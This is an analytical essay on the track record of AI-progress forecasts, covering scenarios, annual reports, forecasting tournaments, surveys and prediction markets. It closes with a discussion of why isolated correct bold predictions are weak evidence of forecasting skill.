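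*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, rated the scenario more favorably than its authors did. It found the scenario only about a month ahead of reality at the end of September 2025, with essentially everything predicted for August having come true. Because the scenario had been published only six months earlier, a one-month lag means that progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace.

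### The scenario was faster than its authors expected

The scenario in *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' best guess, though people often treat it as that guess. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Eli Lifland's median for this milestone was 2030, while the authors' model gave December 2028. Lifland had chosen a later date because the model might have left something out, and by August 2026 thought that 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

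Lifland therefore expected a pace below 100%. March 2027 was 23 months after publication, and Lifland's median of 2030 was 57 to 68 months after it, which implies a pace of about 35% to 40% if progress is steady. The measured pace was 65% to 75%. By this simple calculation, the scenario overestimated the pace of progress, while Lifland, who co-wrote it, underestimated it by a wide margin. The calculation is probably unfair to Lifland, who expected progress to slow later as computing power grew less quickly, so that the pace in the first year or two would be higher than the average.

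A bold scenario can be useful even if its authors think it's on the fast side, because it gives readers a detailed path to check and dates they can correct as evidence comes in. But a scenario is only one path, with no probability attached. Lifland deserves to be judged on the 2030 median, and the scenario's pace is weak evidence of how good that median was.

### The *State of AI Report*'s yearly forecasts

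The *State of AI Report* is an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The report grades its own predictions in the following year's edition. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded by 2026. That is a success rate of 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

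With half credit, the results ranged from 44% for the 2018 predictions to 75% for the 2019 predictions. They also varied by topic. Up to the 2024 edition, predictions about what companies would build and sell scored 75%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, although there were only four of each.

Many of the predictions marked as misses came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The authors think predictions that come true after a one-year deadline should still count as misses. The deadline makes forecasts easy to grade, but forecasters get no credit for being right about the direction if they are wrong about the timing.

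The *State of AI Report* says that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Five of its own 69 predictions were in effect forecasts of no change, such as the prediction that Nvidia's challengers would fail to dent its market position. Four of the five were hits and one was a partial hit. Of the 64 that forecast a change, 29 were hits, 12 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

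Now imagine somebody who always predicted no change. This person would have agreed with the five and rejected the 64.

| How partial hits count | *State of AI Report* | Always no change |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 57% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 49% |

If partial hits count as failures, the no-change forecaster is right about 35 of the 64 changes and four of the other five, or 39 out of 69. If partial hits get half credit, that total falls to 33.5. Which forecaster did better therefore depends on how we count the 13 predictions that came partly true.

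Even on the stricter count, the authors showed some skill. Of the changes they predicted, 45% happened in full within about a year. They also had to think of specific events, while the no-change forecaster only had to react to somebody else's list.

The grading in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is sometimes generous, however. In 2021 the authors predicted that small image-recognition models would match a leading model with a tenth of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They graded this a hit, although the model they cited had a fifth as many parameters and was slightly less accurate (89.5% against 90.9%). They say they never edit a prediction after publishing it, but the list notes that in 2024 they broadened one about an AI company acquiring a chip company to "acquires or builds". They graded that a hit too. If both had been misses, the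 share of full hits would have been 45%. Readers can find such cases because the authors publish a reason for every grade.

They also graded one prediction too early. Before the November 2026 elections took place, they gave a partial hit to the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of them.

People can be wrong about which predictions are bold. When the 2025 predictions came out, *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) said they "mostly seem like matters of course". Its example was the prediction that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. That prediction missed, and only two of the ten were full hits.

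### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Record | Who chose the questions | Who graded them | Partial credit | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Brooks | Brooks | A separate category for things that look like the event | No |
| Kurzweil | Kurzweil | Kurzweil, then Armstrong's volunteers | Grades between right and wrong | No |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Its authors, and outside reviewers | A pace, so every prediction can earn some | No |
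| Legg | Legg | Nobody yet | None | Yes, about 50% by 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | Its authors | Its authors | Half a hit | No |

Kurzweil's 86%, the 75% for *AI 2027* and the 57% for the *State of AI Report* can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Kurzweil's figure is the share of claims that he himself accepted as correct. The *AI 2027* figure compares actual progress with the predicted pace, and a scenario running at 75% of that pace could miss every deadline.

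The questions also differ in difficulty. Most of Brooks's dates are lower bounds, so his predictions hold even if the events never happen, while most of the *State of AI Report*'s predictions come true only if something specific happens within a year. A perfect record on predictions like Brooks's could show less foresight than a 48% record on predictions like the report's, or more if most informed people expected the events much sooner.

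Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether 48% is a good result for the *State of AI Report*. If the report had given each prediction a 20% chance, far more came true than expected, whereas a 90% chance for each would have been badly overconfident. Readers should trust the next ten predictions to very different degrees in these two cases.

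## What tournaments and surveys show about AI milestones

Tournaments and surveys in which everyone answers the same questions allow fairer comparisons than public scorecards do. Several have included questions about AI, and cautious forecasts have done well on some of those and badly on others.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

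By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. On four of them, AI did much better than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the experts' lead in bits.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
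| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.20 bits |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.80 bits |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.11 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.90 bits |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.50 bits |

The experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance, close to the 8% Christiano gave in the bet with Yudkowsky. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no events, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by saying 50% every time.

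The experts' leads add up to 6.0 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 65. A reader who trusted both groups equally beforehand would now give the experts more than 98% of the weight.

Adding the bits is far too generous because it treats the four results as independent. Language models improved on all these tests for much the same reasons, so someone who foresaw one result had a good chance of foreseeing the others. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which few of them can have believed.

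At the other extreme, suppose both groups thought that an AI that won Olympiad gold would certainly reach the other three scores too. The chance of all four is then the chance of gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the other group at 2.3%. The experts' lead shrinks to 1.9 bits, meaning they gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability. If both groups saw the tests as linked to a similar degree, the experts' true lead is probably between 1.9 and 6 bits.

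Another reason for doubt is that three of the results are test scores, and the probabilities for them are presumably the chances of a score at least that high. That measure doesn't penalize forecasts that are too high, so someone who expected perfect scores on everything would look excellent.

### Why overall accuracy was nearly equal

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

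The four AI questions make up about a tenth of the settled questions. If every question counts equally, a lead of one standard deviation on those four adds 0.11 standard deviations to the overall average. The superforecasters could cancel that by doing 0.12 standard deviations better on each of the other 34.

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. A forecast of no change from 2022 would have been within 10,000 tonnes of the actual figure, unless capture had fallen since then.

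The climate results also make the experts' lead on AI harder to interpret. In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI specialists may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, and four related results aren't enough to tell which.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither reason applies to Olympiad gold. A no-change forecast would have predicted no gold, so it would have done even worse than the superforecasters'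 2.3% forecast.

The participants forecast better than educated members of the public, a sample of whom scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The median of the participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is only weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend. Combining forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that nearly everybody shares, such as expecting too little from language models.

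The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy gave the tournament's organisers little of the guidance they had hoped for on whose long-run forecasts to trust. This may be partly because people with very different long-run views had similar expectations for the next few years. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

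More questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. The experts will gain 3.17 bits on the superforecasters if he does and lose 0.12 if he doesn't, so this question could add more to their lead than any of the four AI results did.

### Forecasts of a benchmark before and after a jump

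The record score on MATH shows how the two algorithms can fail on AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for several AI benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The forecasters predicted that the record on MATH would be 12.7% in mid-2022. By then, a new model called Minerva had raised it from about 7% to 50.3%. The forecasters were 38 points too low, but a no-change forecast would have been 43 points too low.

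Anyone extending the trend from there would have overestimated progress instead. Another gain of the same size would have taken the record to about 93% by mid-2023, but *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports an actual figure of 69.6%. The trend forecast would have been about 24 points too high and a no-change forecast about 19 points too low, so extrapolating from a sudden jump can be less accurate than predicting no change.

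Steinhardt did better than both by considering where improvements might come from, such as larger models and better prompting, as well as overall trends. On one question, the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. On the other, MMLU, it fell at the 66th percentile. He admits that two questions are not many and that he forgot an important source of improvement, the extra data used to train larger models.

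The 2022 tournament took place around the time of Minerva's release. In its initial stage, superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, but it did so a year early. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters had missed Minerva, and that the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time.

Forecasters can also stay too close to the present even when they have the relevant facts. In 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing advances would give 74.2%. A commenter who had taken part in both competitions suspected that the platform's design was partly responsible. The platform plotted the current values, which may have drawn uninformed forecasters towards them, and the commenter recalled that an earlier version had limited how wide a forecast could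 be.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, about level with himself. He placed the tournament's AI experts below both, followed by its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The tournament had no question for 2023, so he judged its participants against Metaculus's forecast at the time for 2024.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this experiment in recommending that organisers track different types of forecaster on AI questions that settle within six to 24 months. The authors hope this will show whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight. The 2022 tournament suggests that it may not, at least for forecasts of catastrophe.

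### Metaculus on AI before ChatGPT

An older set of questions shows more clearly how pooling can hide errors. In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had settled.

Open Philanthropy (2023) looked at where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles, with half above the median and half below. They did so across all the questions combined, but results differed by subject. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could have been chance.

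Someone who expected less change than Metaculus did would have outscored it on questions about papers and computing power but done worse on benchmarks. The overestimates were often large, with more outcomes falling below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

The non-benchmark questions were not always good measures of AI progress. Some measured the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run simulations rather than train AI. Others counted new papers over about six months, a number that may depend on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

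About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform distribution over the allowed range, but the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions on Metaculus as a whole. Forecasts with later deadlines didn't score noticeably worse. That is mildly reassuring for forecasts of a year or two, but we can't infer much from it about longer ones.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 people around the end of 2024. Most had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or posts. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior and worried about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

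The starting value in the table is also the no-change forecast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
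| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer than a forecast of no change on six of the seven questions. The exception was public concern, where the median forecast's error was nearly eight times as large. Some of the few people who forecast more than about 5% had expected lost jobs and worries about safety to make AI a much bigger issue. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, thinking that concern would grow but stay low. About a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised three of the starting values, so those respondents had a harder task than the table suggests.

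The largest underestimate was of revenue. Many respondents assumed it would keep growing two- to threefold a year. They also started from too low a figure, because the survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

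Some respondents based their Cybench forecasts on the argument that the tasks were very hard, instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would bring more scrutiny. Both arguments led to forecasts that were too low.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about as good as saying 50% each time, while forecasting no change with certainty would have scored 1, the worst possible. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

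People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by then, but the difference was not significant. Those with shorter timelines forecast higher scores on FrontierMath, at least, but people can also disagree about timelines without disagreeing about benchmarks. Someone may expect AI to do very well on tests and still think that test scores are little help in predicting when it will replace human workers.

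The benchmark results give little reason to prefer 2030 over a later date for human-level machines, because respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those with earlier dates. This weakens an inference in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machines, and that this would "naively" suggest AI is on track for 2030.

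Cotra finished third despite overestimating nearly every benchmark and underestimating revenue at $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that this reverses the usual belief that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be. Cotra expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 94% by September. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project launched the follow-up survey for 2026 in January, and it can't be fully scored until the year ends.

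### Forecasts before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

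Few people had expected this so soon. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a solution was December 2059, about 33 years too late, although only 21 people had contributed to that group of forecasts. Metaculus users also gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, in answer to a question by isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

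In October 2025, traders on a small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of no proof by the deadline at 86%. They gave 8% to a proof by people and AI together, and 3% each to a proof by AI alone and a proof by people alone. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so even people who expected an AI proof could disagree about whether to credit it to AI alone or to people and AI together.

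Evidence from shortly before the proof didn't make it look imminent either. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that a team at Anthropic had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis and that Claude had quickly given up. It then made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie where the hypothesis requires, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. That was a large improvement, but you can't predict from a better lower bound when a proof for all the zeros will arrive.

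The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveyed a larger group, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, about Millennium problems in general in August and September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

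The 20% is close to what history alone would suggest. People had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is about 18%. Many cautious forecasters cited this record. Some bold ones replied that AI had changed the situation. They cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One cautious expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

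The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Someone who said 50% will score 2.32 bits more than someone who said 10% if the answer turns out to be yes, and 0.85 bits less if it turns out to be no.

### How the rules change the result

The answer could still be no, because the panel's question depends on the Clay Institute. The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published and also requires mathematicians to accept it. The prize for the one problem already solved took more than seven years to award.

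Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A proof released in November 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before the end of 2027, so he should outscore the median expert by 0.12 bits for that date. He would gain another 0.97 bits if the institute accepts an AI-assisted solution by 2030, or lose 0.41 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who correctly expected AI to prove a famous theorem in 2026, and gave 60% for 2027 without reading the rules, would still score 1.17 bits worse than the median expert on that question.

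The rules differ for *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, which uses the date someone posts a valid proof found by AI, as long as most mathematicians later accept it. In October 2025, its traders gave an 18% chance of such a proof before 2027. If the Riemann proof counts as found by AI, the answer is yes. The same proof can therefore resolve one question as yes for 2026 and another as no for 2027.

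A question can also name the wrong company. In December 2025, the market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5%. One trader commenting on it put the chance below one in 100,000 for the year and below one in 1,000 over five years. The proof came from Anthropic, so the trader was right about OpenAI and beat the 5% forecast by 0.07 bits. If the question had covered every AI company and the trader had given the same answer, the trader's log score would have been about −17 bits.

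Cotra's forecasts for 2026 raise a similar problem. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is certainly good enough, but Alpöge's guidance makes it debatable whether Claude produced it "from scratch".

Cautious forecasts did well on earlier deadlines. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa with a July 2025 deadline. Traders also gave 1% to *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025. Neither happened, so each forecast scored 0.14 bits better than a forecast of 10% would have. Such forecasts are poor evidence about the following year, because even someone who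 expected a proof in late 2026 could have given 1% for 2025.

### When extending the trend is enough

Cautious forecasts did best on unlikely events with short deadlines, on climate technology and on public concern about AI. They did worst on benchmark scores and company revenue, which were already rising fast. This suggests that many of the misses on AI happened because forecasters expected growth to slow.

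*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts of spending on AI training with estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters forecast 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Over five years, the slowest growth in Epoch AI's range would multiply spending by 4.3, compared with 1.7 for the fastest growth in the superforecasters' range.

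A trend forecast also did well at predicting AI's forecasting ability. In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended that trend and projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

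People had mostly expected this to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. However, those forecasts were for AI beating the benchmark, which is a higher standard than being indistinguishable from it. Good Judgment also objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, so the models have caught up with a fixed score, not people forecasting today.

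Following the trend would not have fixed every miss. Revenue in 2025 grew faster than the trend of two to three times a year, and the jump on MATH made the trend there too steep for the following year. A forecast can also be wrong only about the date. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as no, but AI passed that score within the next nine months.

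The Riemann hypothesis is different because a single unproved conjecture has no past values to extrapolate. Forecasters could track AI's scores on mathematics tests, but they still had to judge how high those scores would need to be before AI could prove the hypothesis. Mayland thought FrontierMath's hardest problems were closer to the Millennium problems than Olympiad questions were, but when asked whether progress on such tests was a useful guide, he said he didn't know.

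## Why one correct bold call is weak evidence of skill

A single correct forecast of an unlikely event is weak evidence of skill. This applies to anyone who confidently forecast in 2025 that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, however perceptive they have looked since November, when Alpöge released the proof found with Claude. Such a success can even be a sign of poor judgment, as the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). Careless people forecast unlikely events more often than careful people do, so they make up a large share of those who get one right.

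### Careful and wild forecasters

Suppose 100 people forecast whether a break will come. Eighty are careful and call a break in only 5% of the cases where one comes. The other 20 are wild and call a break 40% of the time, whether or not one is coming.

When a break comes, on average 4 careful forecasters (5% of 80) and 8 wild ones (40% of 20) have predicted it. So 8 of the 12 forecasters who were right are wild, although wild forecasters are only a fifth of the group. Someone who picks one of the 12 to advise on the next break has a two in three chance of picking a person whose predictions contain no information.

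A second correct call makes it even more likely that the forecaster is wild rather than careful. If another break comes and each person's calls are independent, an average of 3.2 wild forecasters and 0.2 careful ones will have called both breaks, so a person who called both is 16 times as likely to be wild as careful.

False alarms separate careful forecasters from wild ones much better than correct calls do. Suppose careful forecasters call a break in 0.2% of ordinary cases (those where no break comes) and wild forecasters in 40%. A false alarm is then 200 times as likely from a wild forecaster as from a careful one. The table shows how many of the 12 correct callers would also have had no false alarms in earlier ordinary cases.

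| Ordinary cases checked | Careful, no false alarms | Wild, no false alarms | Share who are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 3.98 | 2.88 | 58% |
| 5 | 3.96 | 0.62 | 86% |
| 10 | 3.92 | 0.05 | 99% |

If breaks come in 5% of cases, a careful forecaster's calls of a break are right 57% of the time and a wild forecaster's only 5% of the time, which is the base rate. But the careful forecaster also misses 19 breaks out of 20, and so is right in 95.06% of all cases, hardly better than the 95% for someone who never calls a break.

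Measured by the likelihood ratio, a lone forecaster who said 40% when the experts said 2% gains 4.32 bits on them if the breakthrough comes. But the forecaster loses 0.71 bits on every breakthrough that doesn't come, so one hit offsets only about six false alarms. Somebody who gave 40% to 20 breakthroughs, each of which the experts put at 2%, would finish 9.1 bits behind them if only one came. The comparison is therefore fair to bold forecasters if readers add up all the questions, but counting only the hits overstates their skill.

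### Why overreaction produces more hits

The wild forecasters in this example know nothing, but Denrell and Fang's argument also applies to people who have good information and overreact to it. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that managers who use all the available information seldom predict them, while managers who overreact to a promising signal predict them more often.

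In an invented example, a company launches many products, whose sales are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Before each launch, a market test estimates the product's sales with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 20. Half the variation in test results is noise, so the best forecast is halfway between 100 and the test result. After a test result of 160, a careful manager forecasts 130 and an overreacting manager forecasts 160.

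Suppose sales above 140 count as a big success, and a product sells 150. There is a 69% chance that the overreacting manager forecast a big success, but only a 7% chance that the careful one did, since that would have taken a test result above 180. The overreacting manager is therefore about ten times as likely to have predicted this success, although both saw the same test results. Yet the overreacting manager has worse judgment, with a typical error of 20 compared with 14 for the careful one, and forecasts big successes for 8% of products when only 2% achieve them.

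### The evidence from economists

Denrell and Fang tested this idea in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that people who made wild but successful bets in the laboratory were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes.

The real forecasts came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, says they were quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation over three years. According to Daily Speculations, a finance blog that criticized the study, the forecasts ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005. A forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. The researchers looked at how often each economist made extreme forecasts when the outcome was also more than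 20% away from the average forecast.

The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. Across the panel, the correlation between the measure of extreme forecasts and average error was 0.53, so one accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other, which leaves room for many exceptions.

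Denrell also describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate prediction in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few to forecast high inflation, and he credited an intuition he developed after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

### Objections to the study

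Daily Speculations objects that three years of data are too few and that the data were already old when the study attracted attention. It also argues that the measure would produce this result by chance. Even if nobody on the panel has any skill, people who often stray far from the average will make more correct extreme forecasts and also larger errors. This is close to Denrell and Fang's own argument, so it doesn't refute them, but it means the correlation can't show whether the extreme forecasters were overreacting to real signals or just guessing.

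A 20% threshold is also lower than what most people would call a break. US short-term interest rates were near 1% in 2003. If the average forecast was 1%, a forecast of 1.25% counted as extreme.

Denrell says the study used this survey because its forecasters, unlike television pundits, had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. The forecasters may still have had a reason to stand out. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same panel and found evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. If some forecasters wanted attention, their extreme forecasts may reflect their incentives more than their judgment. Either way, readers would have good reason to discount such forecasts.

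Mitchell and Pearce also found that most of the panel could not beat a random walk model, which in its simplest form predicts no change. This weakens Denrell's advice to listen to people with decent but unexceptional records. The economists closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate, but anyone can achieve that kind of accuracy by copying the average forecast, and an adviser who does so provides no information beyond that average.

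### The forecaster's dilemma

Evaluators can make a similar mistake with a complete set of forecasts if they look only at the cases where something extreme happened. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose each of 100 possible disasters has a 5% chance of happening, and five happen. An honest forecaster says 5% every time, and a doomsayer says 100%. Over all 100 cases, the honest forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0475 and the doomsayer 0.95. On the five disasters alone, the honest forecaster scores 0.9025 and the doomsayer a perfect 0.

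The Brier score is strictly proper, but it stops being proper once the outcome decides which cases count. Even extra weight has this effect. If breaks count *w* times as much as other cases, someone who believes that a break has probability *p* gets the best expected score by stating

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If a scoring rule gives cases with a break from the status quo ten times the weight of other cases, a person who believes a break has a 5% chance should state 34% to get the best expected score. Ignoring every case without a break is like making that weight infinite, and the person should then state 100%, whatever they believe.

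Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases of a quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, which made up one third of the variance. Another forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew the predictable part too but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average errors and their CRPS, the score that takes distance into account, for all the cases and for the highest 5% of outcomes. Lower numbers are better.

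| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist's average error across all outcomes is almost four times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist does best on the highest 5% of outcomes. The perfect forecaster does badly on those because they were high mostly for unpredictable reasons.

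The dilemma fades as outcomes become more predictable. In this setup, adding 2.5 reduces squared error on the highest 5% only if at least about 61% of the variance is unpredictable, and in the simulation 67% was. Denrell makes a similar distinction between fields. A runner can't win the Olympic 100 metres by luck, because only very fast runners qualify, but a trader can have a great year without much skill.

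Public debate often chooses which forecasters to discuss based on what happened afterward. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the media paid a lot of attention to economists who had predicted it, and people assumed they were better forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors accused six scientists and an official of failing to warn the public, and a court convicted them of manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

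The bet on Olympiad gold avoided this problem because Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the question before anyone knew the answer. Readers of the 2022 tournament repeat the problem if they single out the four AI questions for their surprising results and leave out the climate questions, on which the experts did worse than the superforecasters.

### Grouping cases by forecast

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) proposes grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For financial crises, an evaluator might take all the years in which a forecaster gave a 10% chance and check whether a crisis occurred in about 10% of them. Looking only at the crisis years would make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster seem to have missed every crisis.

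Tichy's main example is a supermarket that forecasts the average daily sales of thousands of items. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because a forecast of average sales can't be negative. Most of the day's best sellers had forecasts that were too low. Both happen even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who takes all the items forecast to sell ten should find that they sold about ten on average, though some sold four and others 17.

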